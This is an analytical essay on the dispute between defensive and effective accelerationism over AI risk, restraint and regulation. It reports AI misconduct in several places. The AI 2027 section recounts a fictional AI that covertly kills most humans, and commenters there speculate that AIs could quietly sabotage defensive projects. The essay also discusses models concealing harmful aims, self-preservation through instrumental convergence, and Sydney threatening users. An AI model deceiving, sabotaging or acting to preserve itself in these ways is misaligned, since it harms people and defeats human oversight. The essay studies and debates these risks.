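# Does Defensive Accelerationism Concede Too Much to AI Safety? The Accelerationist Objections and the Replies

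## What are effective and defensive accelerationism, and how did they come to disagree?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) and defensive accelerationism (d/acc) are two views on how to develop powerful technology, especially artificial intelligence. Supporters of e/acc want technology to advance as fast as possible and trust markets to deal with the consequences. Supporters of d/acc also want fast progress, but they would speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and spread power instead of concentrating it. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", co-founded e/acc in 2022. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed d/acc in November 2023.

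Both men think technology has made human life far better, both distrust concentrated power, and Buterin introduced d/acc as a kind of e/acc. But they disagree about AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Buterin takes its warnings seriously enough that in January 2025 he sketched legal and technical restraints on AI. Accelerationists object that this concedes too much.

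### The origins and tenets of e/acc

Verdon announced the movement in a May 2022 tweet that he later admitted was partly a joke. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) traces its background to the early Covid pandemic, when a handful of pseudonymous Twitter users began holding late-night voice discussions about where the world was heading. Many of them worked at large technology companies, found the bureaucracy stifling, and hid their names to avoid trouble with their employers. Verdon, then at Google's parent company Alphabet, said he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes. He left Alphabet, moved back in with his parents, spent about $100,000 on AI chips, and founded Extropic to build a new kind of computing hardware. Forbes published his real name in December 2023, against his wishes.

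The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. Accelerationists call people with such worries "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Two public warnings in 2023 gave them more people to criticise. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Asparouhova thinks e/acc spread because many technologists found it strange and disheartening to see colleagues warn the public about their work.

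Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the latter the other founder and still pseudonymous, had by then set down the basic doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the claim that thermodynamics favours forms of life and intelligence that capture ever more energy, and they treat capitalism as one of those forms. They argue that a regulator will fail in a system as complex as the economy, because it sees only part of that system, as information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and must reason with models simple enough for humans to follow. They add that corruption at the top will spread downwards. Markets do better, in their view, because they run many different experiments at once. They borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that heavy regulation slows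 adaptation by reducing variety, and that the free market should find the uses for new technologies.

The biological analogy is incomplete because selection improves a population only if it survives its failures, and Jezos and bayeslord do not consider an experiment that could fail badly enough to prevent any more. Much of the later argument with Buterin is about whether AI could be such an experiment.

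They also claim no particular loyalty to biological life. Verdon considers himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to move to non-biological forms so that it can spread to the stars. This view is further from Buterin's than anything they write about markets, because one of his stated fears is a future in which humans survive only as the pets of machines.

Asparouhova reports that both founders have repeatedly supported efforts to align AI with human welfare, and bayeslord called "reliability engineering" valuable. They object to letting fear guide policy and to the people they believe are exploiting that fear. Verdon made the second objection in December 2023, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*) that his movement had been calling out proposals from incumbent AI companies that might serve regulatory capture. Regulatory capture means that regulation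 comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain, often by shutting out smaller rivals.

### Andreessen's manifesto

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a far larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), posted in October on the website of his firm, a16z. In it he set out techno-optimism, the view that technology and markets are the main source of human progress and that governments should leave them free. Growth, he wrote, comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Because populations are shrinking in the developed world and resources are limited, he argued, only technology can sustain growth. He argued that markets should organise technology because the people closest to the buyer have the relevant knowledge and central planners cannot collect it. He called the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital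 machine", a phrase he took from the philosopher Nick Land, and described it as an upward spiral in which competition selects the best ideas.

He also relied on an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of the value it generates, and the other 98 percent goes to society. The estimate measures how the gains from innovation are divided, not whether the market will choose safe innovations over dangerous ones, which is the point Buterin would press.

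Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and he called deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He then listed enemies, insisting that they were bad ideas and not bad people. The list began with stagnation and included central planning, "de-growth", the precautionary principle, regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels. The precautionary principle holds that innovators should hold back until they can show a technology is safe, and he blamed it for the failure to build civilian nuclear power. He treated "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" as names for a single sixty-year campaign of demoralisation. Someone who thinks AI very dangerous could still share his worry about regulatory capture, so that objection does not depend on the rest of the manifesto.

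Andreessen included the accounts of both e/acc founders among his "patron saints", and 404 Media noted that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle. At the end of 2023, e/acc differed little from the most prominent statement of techno-optimism.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, replied to Andreessen six weeks later and began by agreeing with most of his case. He showed a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the two world wars and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips in a rising line. He thought the US drug regulator was far too ready to delay treatments, and said he was uneasy about slowing down even a single sector.

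Buterin objected that "not just magnitude but also direction matters". He illustrated this with three versions of an internet meme about a traveller on a road. Opponents of technology see safety behind the traveller and dystopia ahead. Accelerationists see danger behind and one road leading to utopia. Buterin saw danger behind and a fork ahead, with some branches leading to good places and others to bad ones. He later told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, that a bear is chasing the traveller, so the traveller cannot stand still.

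Buterin used environmental history to argue that the pursuit of profit would not lead people to the right branch of technology. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Air pollution fell because people worked to reduce it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. In each case, newer technology repaired the damage from older technology, but only because people had decided that it should, and he denied that any "inexorable" techno-capital machine was responsible.

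These cases support the claim that markets alone sometimes lead to bad choices. They give weaker support to Buterin's optimism about steering, since all three harms built up visibly over decades, which left time to correct them. He believed AI might leave less room for correction. He described it as a new type of mind that could overtake human beings, and thought that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, could in the worst case kill everyone. Accelerationists reject the doom premises behind that fear, which are that such an AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity.

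His second reservation was about weapons. He wrote that enthusiasm for military technology requires believing that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side of most conflicts, and he asked whether being an e/acc meant betting everything on the present and future morals of the American government.

### What the d stands for

Buterin gave the letter four meanings: defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential.

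Defence refers to the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to protect. Buterin thinks this balance shapes politics as well as safety. Mountains helped Switzerland stay independent while leaving a lot of power to its cantons, and nothing similar developed on the open Eurasian steppe. Technology can have the same effect as the mountains. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to coerce people during an epidemic if vaccines come quickly.

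Decentralisation is a condition on how people obtain that protection. Buterin complained of plans to save the world by "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He was writing days after OpenAI's board had tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he called the company's structure an abject failure because five people had acted on secret information and had not explained themselves until the staff threatened to leave. Democracy covers tools that help large groups reach decisions, such as pol.is, a program that finds points of agreement between factions. Buterin admitted that calling these tools defensive was a stretch. The word "differential" comes from effective altruist writing on differential development, which means advancing some technologies ahead of others so that protection arrives before danger.

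He sorted the technologies themselves into four fields and filled each with examples.

- In the physical world he rated resilient infrastructure above anti-missile systems. His example was Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. (Starlink belongs to one company, so it meets the defensive test better than the decentralised one.)
- In biology, he described work by Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall and requires its projects to be open source. Among other things it supports research on far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that can disinfect indoor air.
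- His favourite cyber-defence is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving one fact without revealing any others. A passport holder could prove that she is a unique citizen of her country without disclosing which citizen.
- Information defence deals with cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. Community Notes, the system on Twitter that attaches readers' corrections to posts, selects notes that users from across the political spectrum approve, in preference to those that are merely popular.

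Buterin conceded that the boundaries of "defence" are blurry. Nuclear weapons favour attack while nuclear power is neutral, and a technology may play different roles over different periods. He compared "defence" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they disagree about exactly what it covers. That vagueness is acceptable in a slogan, but it makes it harder to decide which projects to fund or restrain, and accelerationists who doubt that anybody can steer technology can use it to argue their case.

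### Three positions Buterin rejects

In January 2025 Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, reviewed the first year and explained his position by removing one part of it at a time.

Without defence, d/acc becomes decentralised acceleration, which is e/acc with many builders and no dominant one. Buterin noted that some people who hold this view call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as offence. He accepted that it might prevent a dictatorship by one faction. But where attack is easy, he argued, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody who poses as a protector and then never gives up power. Dispersing AI among many owners also does not stop AI systems as a whole from displacing humans as a whole.

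A programme that keeps defence and acceleration but accepts central control has the opposite fault. The extreme version is a thought experiment in which everyone wears a tag that uploads encrypted audio and video for machines to inspect. Buterin was equally interested in milder versions, such as closed-source habits in biotechnology that shield products from public scrutiny. He objects that the danger often comes from the centre. He cited Covid: government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and vaccine mandates provoked a backlash that could last for decades.

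The remaining combination is decentralised defence without acceleration, which amounts to slowing technology or economic growth. Buterin thought this would be harmful, because growth has done so much good, and unstable, because whoever quietly cheats gets ahead. He accepted that restraint sometimes holds, as with nuclear non-proliferation, but said that it "cannot work forever". An accelerationist would say nearly the same about a pause in AI.

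### From praise to objection

The first responses to d/acc were friendly. Fortune (2023) introduced the essay as the latest of Buterin's "important treatises", and a writer at Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, found it far more nuanced than the positions of either effective altruists or accelerationists. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024, told him that both people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down had praised the essay. Wiblin thought it might be the only thing that Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account devoted to warnings about AI, had both retweeted approvingly. Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit for Britain, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world, and the start-up incubator he co-founded opened a programme for it.

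Buterin thought his essay had pleased everyone because he took seriously both the fear that AI might kill everyone and the fear that attempts to prevent this might create a totalitarian world government. Wiblin suggested, more cynically, that it had pleased everyone because it had not chosen a side. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more good by telling people who already wanted to build what they should build.

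The cynical reading has some merit. A retweet is weak evidence of agreement, and in 2023 an accelerationist could embrace d/acc without supporting a single new law. But Buterin had already hinted at restraint. He had told libertarians that d/acc would accept government intervention if cultural pressure failed. He had also run nine small online polls, and in each a majority preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly over it. He asked, without answering, whether banning the most advanced research and requiring everything else to be open source might be more popular than licensing.

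Critics from the AI safety side argued to Buterin that building defences was a fine plan for a world with fifty years to spare, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his essay, and in January 2025 he answered it with two proposals for a world in which the risk is high and time is short. He would support liability rules that decide who must pay when an AI system causes harm. If he became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would add a soft pause, meaning the ability to cut the world's available compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI) by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. His critics' case is weaker wherever they treat these conditional proposals as a standing demand, but an accelerationist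 could now say that Buterin was drifting towards the central control and the slowdown he had rejected in the same essay.

Verdon and Buterin debated each other directly on 25 March 2026 in a16z crypto's podcast *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), joined by Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of a16z crypto, and Shaw Walters, founder of Eliza Labs. They spent much of the debate on common ground, including open source and AI that runs on people's own machines, but they also argued over whether anyone can steer acceleration and whether anyone should slow AI down. Andreessen's firm, which had published the manifesto in 2023, republished the debate in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Lazzarin has also recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

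The disagreement over d/acc itself sharpened after January 2025 and centred on steering and slowing AI. Most of the accelerationists' arguments are older. Andreessen wrote before d/acc had a name, and Verdon's remarks about capture concerned incumbent AI companies. The objections below apply these arguments to Buterin's programme.

- By granting the doom premises, d/acc lends respectability to a fear that Verdon considers self-fulfilling, since people who expect a terrible future make it more likely.
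- Nobody understands technology or the economy well enough to steer them, so a plan to accelerate only the good parts will fail or do harm.
- Liability for AI harm would weigh most on small developers and on those who release open weights, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.
- A mechanism for cutting the world's compute in an emergency could become a permanent means of control.
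- Slower AI means later cures and fewer accidents prevented, and people will die of the delay.
- Large AI companies will turn rules made in the name of safety into a barrier against their competitors.

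## Which parts of the AI doom argument does defensive accelerationism accept?

The argument that a powerful authority should control AI because AI might kill everyone depends on five premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

- Superintelligence may come soon, meaning in years and not generations.
- AI differs in kind from earlier technology, so the good record of earlier technology is a poor guide to it.
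- If people carry on as they are, the outcome may be catastrophic.
- Building defences may not be enough, and somebody may have to hold AI back.
- The way to hold it back is to give control to a central authority.

Buterin accepts that AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and that it could end in catastrophe. He is unsure about the timing, supports restraint more than he used to, and rejects central control. Verdon and Andreessen reject most of the doom argument, though Verdon accepts more of it than his reputation suggests.

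| Premise | Buterin | Verdon | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may come soon | Perhaps; it could take five years or fifty | Expects machines to go far beyond human ability, without a sudden break | Ranks AI with electricity and microchips, or above them |
| AI differs in kind | Yes, it is a new type of mind | Partly; machines may become a new form of life, but by the same process that produced every other form | No, people own and control it like any other technology |
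| The default may be catastrophic | Yes, with a probability of about 10 percent in 2023 and 8 or 9 percent in 2024 | No; the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power between groups of people | No, software has no desires |
| Restraint may be needed | Yes, if the risk is high and time is short; since July 2025 he has also called slower superintelligence good in general | No, "accelerate or die" | No, delay costs lives |
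| Central control is the remedy | No | No | No |

All three men give the same answer in the bottom row. Even the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, presented the 2023 essay in its newsletter (*AISN #27*) as an alternative to government control of AI for everyone's protection. Accelerationists who accuse Buterin of accepting the whole doom argument are therefore wrong about the part they fear most, unless the restraints he supports turn out to need a central authority.

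### A new kind of mind, at an uncertain date

Buterin's case for treating AI as different from other technologies depends on which earlier events he compares it with. In 2023 he described two groups. The first includes the printing press, contraception, aeroplanes and the wheel, whose opponents on balance turned out to be wrong. The second consists mostly of events in which one form of life overtook another, such as multicellular life passing single cells and humans passing monkeys. Centuries of experience with inventions are reassuring if AI belongs in the first group, but the second offers only a handful of cases, and in those the newcomers often harmed whatever they replaced.

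He admitted to 80,000 Hours in 2024 that AI had so far been a tool. He expected that to change, because machines kept passing tests that people had said only humans could pass. He was extrapolating, though from a long series of cases.

Andreessen classes AI with other inventions. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, four months before his manifesto, Andreessen (2023) wrote that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". According to Aktagon's (2026) summary of the essay, he considers the fear that AI will kill everyone a category error, because evolution never shaped mathematics and code to struggle for survival, and so they have no wants. He still considers AI important, and Fortune (2023) quoted him ranking it alongside electricity and microchips, and probably beyond them.

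Andreessen's point about desire does not answer Buterin's argument, which rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A capable enough system with almost any goal therefore has a reason to gather resources and protect itself, and humans are a predictable threat to its safety. It does not need a wish to live, just as a chess program defends its king without one. To rebut this, Andreessen would have to show that AI systems will not pursue goals over long periods, or that engineers can reliably give them safe goals.

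An accelerationist who attacks Buterin for treating AI as a possible new form of life has to attack Verdon as well. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for the podcast Manifold, Verdon predicted that people would soon argue seriously about whether machines are conscious, and he asked for a morality that does not depend on whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. But he denied that there would be a sudden break. He compared the "singularity" to the horizon of a black hole, which looks like an edge to an observer outside but which a falling traveller crosses smoothly.

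Buterin commits to very little on AI timelines. In 2024 he put some probability on five years, some on fifty and some on five hundred. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he noted that the length of task an AI can complete on its own had been doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, AI systems could work unsupervised for the equivalent of a whole human career by the mid-2030s. He said his own expectations were later than 2027 and declined to argue the point further. But his 2024 range still includes some very short timelines, and the case for restraint depends mainly on those.

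### Is 8 or 9 percent a concession?

People who worry about AI often state a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that it ends in something like extinction. Buterin's was around 10 percent in 2023. In 2024 he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that it had fallen to "maybe 9%, maybe 8%". He thought AI had improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before. He suggested this might be because companies had already made a one-time leap to spending vastly more on training. He was less convinced by another explanation, that engineers had begun to take the risk seriously and slow down.

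His estimate was close to that of machine-learning researchers. In 2023 he had cited a survey from the previous year in which they gave, on average, a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone. He compared this to a person's chance of dying from injuries and other non-biological causes.

An 8 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 640 million expected deaths, not counting future generations, so the estimate is not a dismissal of the risk, though some accelerationists might treat it as one. Wiblin, whose own estimate was similar, said the benefits of AI would outweigh a risk of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and companies should then hurry, but hurrying would be crazy if the risk were one in two. He thought anything between 1 and 10 percent was close to "maximally inconvenient", because it was not obvious whether to hurry. Buterin agreed and compared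 it to Covid, which was deadly enough to frighten people but not to unite them.

But a probability of disaster does not tell anyone what to do about it. Suppose *p* is the chance of catastrophe without restraint, *r* is the share of that chance that restraint would remove, and *L* is the loss. Restraint also has ordinary costs *C*, such as delayed medicines, and it adds some chance *q* of a permanent tyranny, whose badness is *T*. Restraint is worth having when

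*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *T*.

If *p* is 8 percent and a treaty would remove a tenth of it, the treaty would cut extinction risk by 0.8 percentage points. If it also added one percentage point of risk of permanent tyranny, and tyranny is as bad as extinction, the treaty would do more harm than good even before counting its ordinary drawbacks. If it instead removed half the extinction risk, it would cut that risk by four points and would probably be worthwhile. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how Buterin can agree with AI safety advocates about *p* and still disagree with them about nearly every policy. He has conceded that the subject deserves a calculation, which someone who puts *p* at one in ten thousand would hardly need to do.

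Buterin's figure also understates what he accepts because Wiblin asked about terrible outcomes "like extinction". Buterin also fears a future in which machines treat people kindly but decide everything for them, which he called "an attractor that is very hard to escape" in 2023. He did not estimate its probability. In August 2025, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025), he added that humanity is not good enough at reconciling its values to ensure that a superintelligent AI benefits everyone. Verdon told Manifold that he is at peace with this whole range of futures, including those in which machines have no remaining tie to humans. He and Buterin disagree about what is worth preserving, so better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement.

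### The objection: untestable, endless and self-fulfilling

Verdon aims his arguments at "doomers" in general, so they apply to Buterin only where he shares the doomers' premises. He agrees with them to a considerable extent about the danger itself.

He complains that the premises aren't tied to measurement. He told Manifold that people who argue in ordinary language can easily hide bad assumptions in it, and that someone who reasons perfectly from a bad assumption still gets the wrong answer. An accelerationist can add that if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Each year without a disaster is consistent with a disaster later, and a model's good behavior is consistent with the model concealing harmful aims until it can act on them. Buterin himself called the extinction case "a speculative hypothesis" and warned against hypotheses built from long chains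 of events. He took this one seriously because it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny, but that scrutiny was debate, not empirical testing.

On this view, Buterin also shifts the burden of proof when he grants a roughly one in twelve chance that AI ends the world. Critics normally have to show that a new technology is dangerous. Once a prominent technologist concedes a risk that large, AI developers have to show that theirs is safe, which they cannot do if nobody can test the claim either way. Because the imagined loss is so large, even the smallest remaining doubt outweighs any benefit they can name. Andreessen blamed this reasoning, known as the precautionary principle, for the failure to build nuclear power, and the objection is that Buterin has accepted it for the most important technology of all.

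Verdon's most distinctive argument is that the fear causes the harm. He calls this "hyperstition", meaning that a belief helps to bring about what it describes. He argues that people predict the world and also steer it towards what they expect. For example, he said, researchers obsessed with terrible viruses explore the designs closest to them, and then one escapes from a laboratory. He also said that Anthropic caused its own troubles with its Mythos and Fable models by training a model specifically for cyber-weapons, though he offered no evidence for this. And he argued that if machines ever come to care about their own survival, a subculture that wants to unplug them and bomb data centres will give them a reason to fight.

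### How well the objection holds up

The complaint about testing applies to extinction itself, but not to much of what would lead to it. Researchers can observe whether AI systems work around obstacles, whether they help attackers more than defenders, and how fast they improve. Buterin lowered his estimate because of something he thought he had observed. By the same reasoning, he should raise it when progress speeds up, but he gave no new figure in either of his 2025 essays.

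Verdon's alternative is no easier to test. He said he could "pretty much guarantee" that centralised AI would fall into the hands of self-interested people, and he described a world government whose single AI manufactures public consent, stifles progress and leaves civilisation to be destroyed by an asteroid. His fear has more historical support, since there have been many tyrannies and no extinctions caused by machines, but his scenario is also untested and depends on many steps.

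The burden of proof shifts completely to builders only for someone who counts the risk of AI catastrophe and ignores the risk of tyranny. Buterin counts both, and he has not asked all builders to prove their work safe. He told 80,000 Hours that regulators should explicitly exempt anything that runs on realistic consumer hardware, and that hobbyists need ways to be sure they are within the law without hiring a lawyer. The objection is stronger as a prediction about politics, because a legislator can quote Buterin's 8 percent estimate and leave out his fear of tyranny. But that is a risk of being candid, and it would be strange to ask him to report a number he does not believe.

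Verdon's best example of hyperstition is the laboratory leak, and Buterin largely agrees, since he too suspects that risky virus research may have caused Covid. He makes a similar complaint about AI safety work, which he supports except where it turns into making models more capable. But the virus could leak only because somebody made it, and people with the same fear could have worked on air filters instead, which carry no such risk. If hyperstition is a reason to avoid dangerous research, it is also a reason to prefer the passive defences that d/acc recommends.

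Expecting a disaster is a weaker cause of it, because warnings can also prevent the disasters they describe. Governments signed the treaty that saved the ozone layer because they believed a forecast. Verdon needs a reason to think that warnings about AI make disaster more likely, and he can find one in the AI industry. He recalled that every AI laboratory was a "doomer lab" when he arrived in the Bay Area, and he says the effective altruist and doomer school of thought produced Anthropic, which he accuses of trying to build a single dominant AI. This ought to embarrass the AI safety movement, but it embarrasses Buterin less, because in July 2025 he criticised the common idea that a well-meaning person should join a leading laboratory to help it win faster.

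The example of machines fighting back helps Buterin more than Verdon. It assumes that an AI that wants to persist would treat hostile humans as a threat and act against them, which is instrumental convergence again. Verdon says that current models have "little to no interest in self-persistence", since they start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, but he adds that this might change. His own theory of nature holds that every system tries to maximise its persistence, so he cannot easily call the danger imaginary. He can consistently argue only that people should avoid provoking such an AI.

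### How short timelines led Buterin to restraint

Buterin moved towards restraint because of critics on the AI safety side, and the accelerationists had little to do with it. The critics argue that if defences such as clean indoor air and secure software can be developed and spread before superintelligence arrives, people can simply build them. But on the critics' timeline superintelligence is about six years away, and few people think anyone could refit the world's buildings and rewrite its software in that time. Speeding up the defences helps, but if they still won't be ready in time, somebody has to delay superintelligence too.

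In 2024 Buterin already called this a fair criticism. He told 80,000 Hours that because he was so unsure about timelines, it made sense to work on projects suited to all of them, and that long-term projects at least answer the question of what people would be buying time for. This does not really answer the objection, because a fifty-year project does not help people who have only five years. When Wiblin pressed him for a policy that could satisfy people who distrust all authority, he called this a challenging problem. He praised the British government, which was learning to evaluate models before trying to regulate them. He said that a government acting too late may get everyone killed, while one acting too early raises a false alarm and makes enemies. He conceded that nobody knows whether there will be a clear warning between those two points.

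A second fear, of totalitarianism, held Buterin back. Wiblin suggested that a disagreement about whom to trust lies beneath the public quarrel over rogue AI. Some people mainly fear anarchy, in which nobody can stop a dangerous AI or the people who misuse it. Others mainly fear totalitarianism, and they hate any plan that gives one authority control over chips and algorithms, whatever danger it is supposed to prevent. Wiblin attributed his relative trust in governments to a pleasant childhood in Australia. Buterin replied that he came from "Mother Russia". He described how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and visit them at night days or weeks later. He did not think this distrust was peculiar to libertarians. People who might accept their own government as world dictator would feel differently, he said, if they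 had to roll dice to decide which major government got the job.

Accelerationists answer both fears by proposing to spread AI so widely that no machine or government can dominate. Buterin saw the appeal but doubted that such a balance would last. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between any two stays fixed, but if greater capability raises that rate, the leader pulls away. Suppose each system's capability grows at a rate proportional to the square of its current level, and one system starts 10 percent ahead. By the time the follower has grown tenfold, the leader is eleven times as capable. A single breakthrough could widen the gap even faster.

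By January 2025 Buterin distrusted both a central authority and a free-for-all, and he accepted that defences might come too late. He admitted that his first essay had offered no way to "slow down the bad" beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. For the "least convenient world", where the risk is high and superintelligence perhaps five years away, he supported two conditional restraints, liability and the soft pause. But he was cautious about new rules because he thought militaries were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt militaries from safety rules. He also called both restraints stopgaps that make sense only if people use the time to build defences, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

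Buterin went further six months later, writing in his July essay that slowing superintelligence down is "still good", with no mention of a least convenient world. He wrote that it would be safer for superintelligence to arrive in ten years than in three, and safer still in thirty. He was glad that American politicians had rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive way to slow risky progress. The emergency cut in computing power remains conditional, but accelerationists who say he wants superintelligence to arrive later are now correct.

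Accelerationists could exploit a gap in this reasoning. Buterin also says that present-day AI is one of the best tools for building defences, so a restraint that slows AI in general increases *S* but may also increase *D*. Such a restraint helps only if it delays the danger more than it delays the protection.

### Would defenders be helpless?

The July essay mainly attacks a different part of the doom argument. In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others had published AI 2027, a detailed story in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that apparently nobody involved expected events to move quite so fast. In one of the story's two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030, finds humans in the way, and secretly infects most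 of them with engineered diseases. A chemical spray then triggers the diseases, and drones kill the survivors.

Buterin grants most of the story up to the point where the AI kills people. He objects that in the story the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in people's buildings.

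He works through the weapons in turn. For disease, he estimates that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles. That might be true near the top of the range. Textbooks usually say that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 brings that to one or below, so outbreaks shrink, but dividing by 10 leaves it above one, so the disease still spreads. His argument does not require a perfect defence, however, because he thinks a high chance that an attack would even partly fail would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

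He expects defenders to have the advantage over hackers in the long run. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, the attacker will break into many systems, but once developers have the same tool, they can find the bugs before they release the software. He supports this with a trend line of falling bug rates that he got from an AI research assistant, which is thin evidence, and he admits that many security experts are more pessimistic. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them when something is manipulating them. In a short crisis, it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and some programmers.

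Kokotajlo answered in comments on his LessWrong post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that in the bad ending, nobody has learned in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal assistant to install. Abram Demski, another commenter, added that AI systems would be building the defences, and that the best of these systems would all belong to the hostile coalition. They could quietly fail to build whatever would stop them, or build a poor version. Tom Davidson thought this would be risky for the AIs, because employees could ask human experts for their own list of the best defensive projects and grow suspicious if the AI had missed an obvious one. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicion would lead to action. He said the public does not want OpenAI to gather unaccountable power but cannot agree on whether the company's behaviour is sinister or only a little disappointing.

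Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. If defence naturally keeps pace with attack, somebody should have built one. The harm in his example is minor, but the example counts against the view that defences appear without deliberate effort, a view Buterin has never held.

Buterin and Kokotajlo can both be right, because they are imagining different worlds. Buterin's defences work if somebody outside the hostile coalition has a trustworthy AI that is nearly as strong as the leader. He writes that defence is unrealistic where one actor gets very far ahead. Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines would leave more room for defence, and that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right. Neither can show that the leaders will stay close together. Buterin's 2025 argument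 depends on this, although he doubted it in 2024.

This part of Buterin's thinking is good news for accelerationists. Verdon told Manifold that the greatest danger is "a huge gap in capabilities" and that the answer is to spread AI as widely as possible. Buterin now thinks much the same about gaps and also wants AI capabilities widely distributed. But he adds, as Verdon would not, that openness alone doesn't make it good to increase frontier AI capabilities.

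### Evidence from current systems

No experiment on today's AI can show whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Current systems offer some evidence on the earlier steps in the argument, but it is mixed.

The most reassuring evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), in which Hong and colleagues tested whether help from AI models made 153 novices better at a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The help made no significant difference. This counts against the fear that chatbots had already given untrained people the practical skills to make a biological weapon. It is also a reason not to infer what people can do at a laboratory bench from how well a model answers questions about it. But with only 153 participants, the trial could have missed a modest effect, and developers have since released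 much stronger models. Hong and colleagues also did not study experts, or an AI acting for itself. Their result gives Buterin a reason to worry less about amateur bioterrorists in 2025, but it does not address his fear of a superintelligent adversary.

The evidence from hacking is more worrying. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their own software. It cited a leap in the model's ability to hack.

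Such a leap supports the premise that powerful AI may come sooner than people plan for, at least in one field, and it weakens the impression of slowing progress that led Buterin to lower his estimate in 2024. Its effect on the balance between attack and defence is less clear. Buterin's optimism about software depends on developers finding the bugs first, and a model that hacks well helps whoever has it. Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders first, which is roughly what differential development recommends. Verdon drew a different lesson, telling Manifold that nobody would have been arguing about Mythos if OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had had models as strong, because no single company would have held such a lead. None of this shows whether an AI would attack on its own initiative.

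Chatbot behaviour gives only a hint about that. Buterin reminded 80,000 Hours that in early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began producing lines such as "You are an enemy of mine and of Bing". He thought this was when many people first realised that AI could be frightening.

The threats made by Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, are awkward for Andreessen's claim that people control AI like any other technology, since it is hard to believe that Microsoft wanted its search engine to threaten customers. But the threats were only text. They do not show that a model pursues goals over long periods, gathers resources or wants to survive, as the instrumental convergence argument requires, and they are consistent with Verdon's claim that current models care little about their own persistence.

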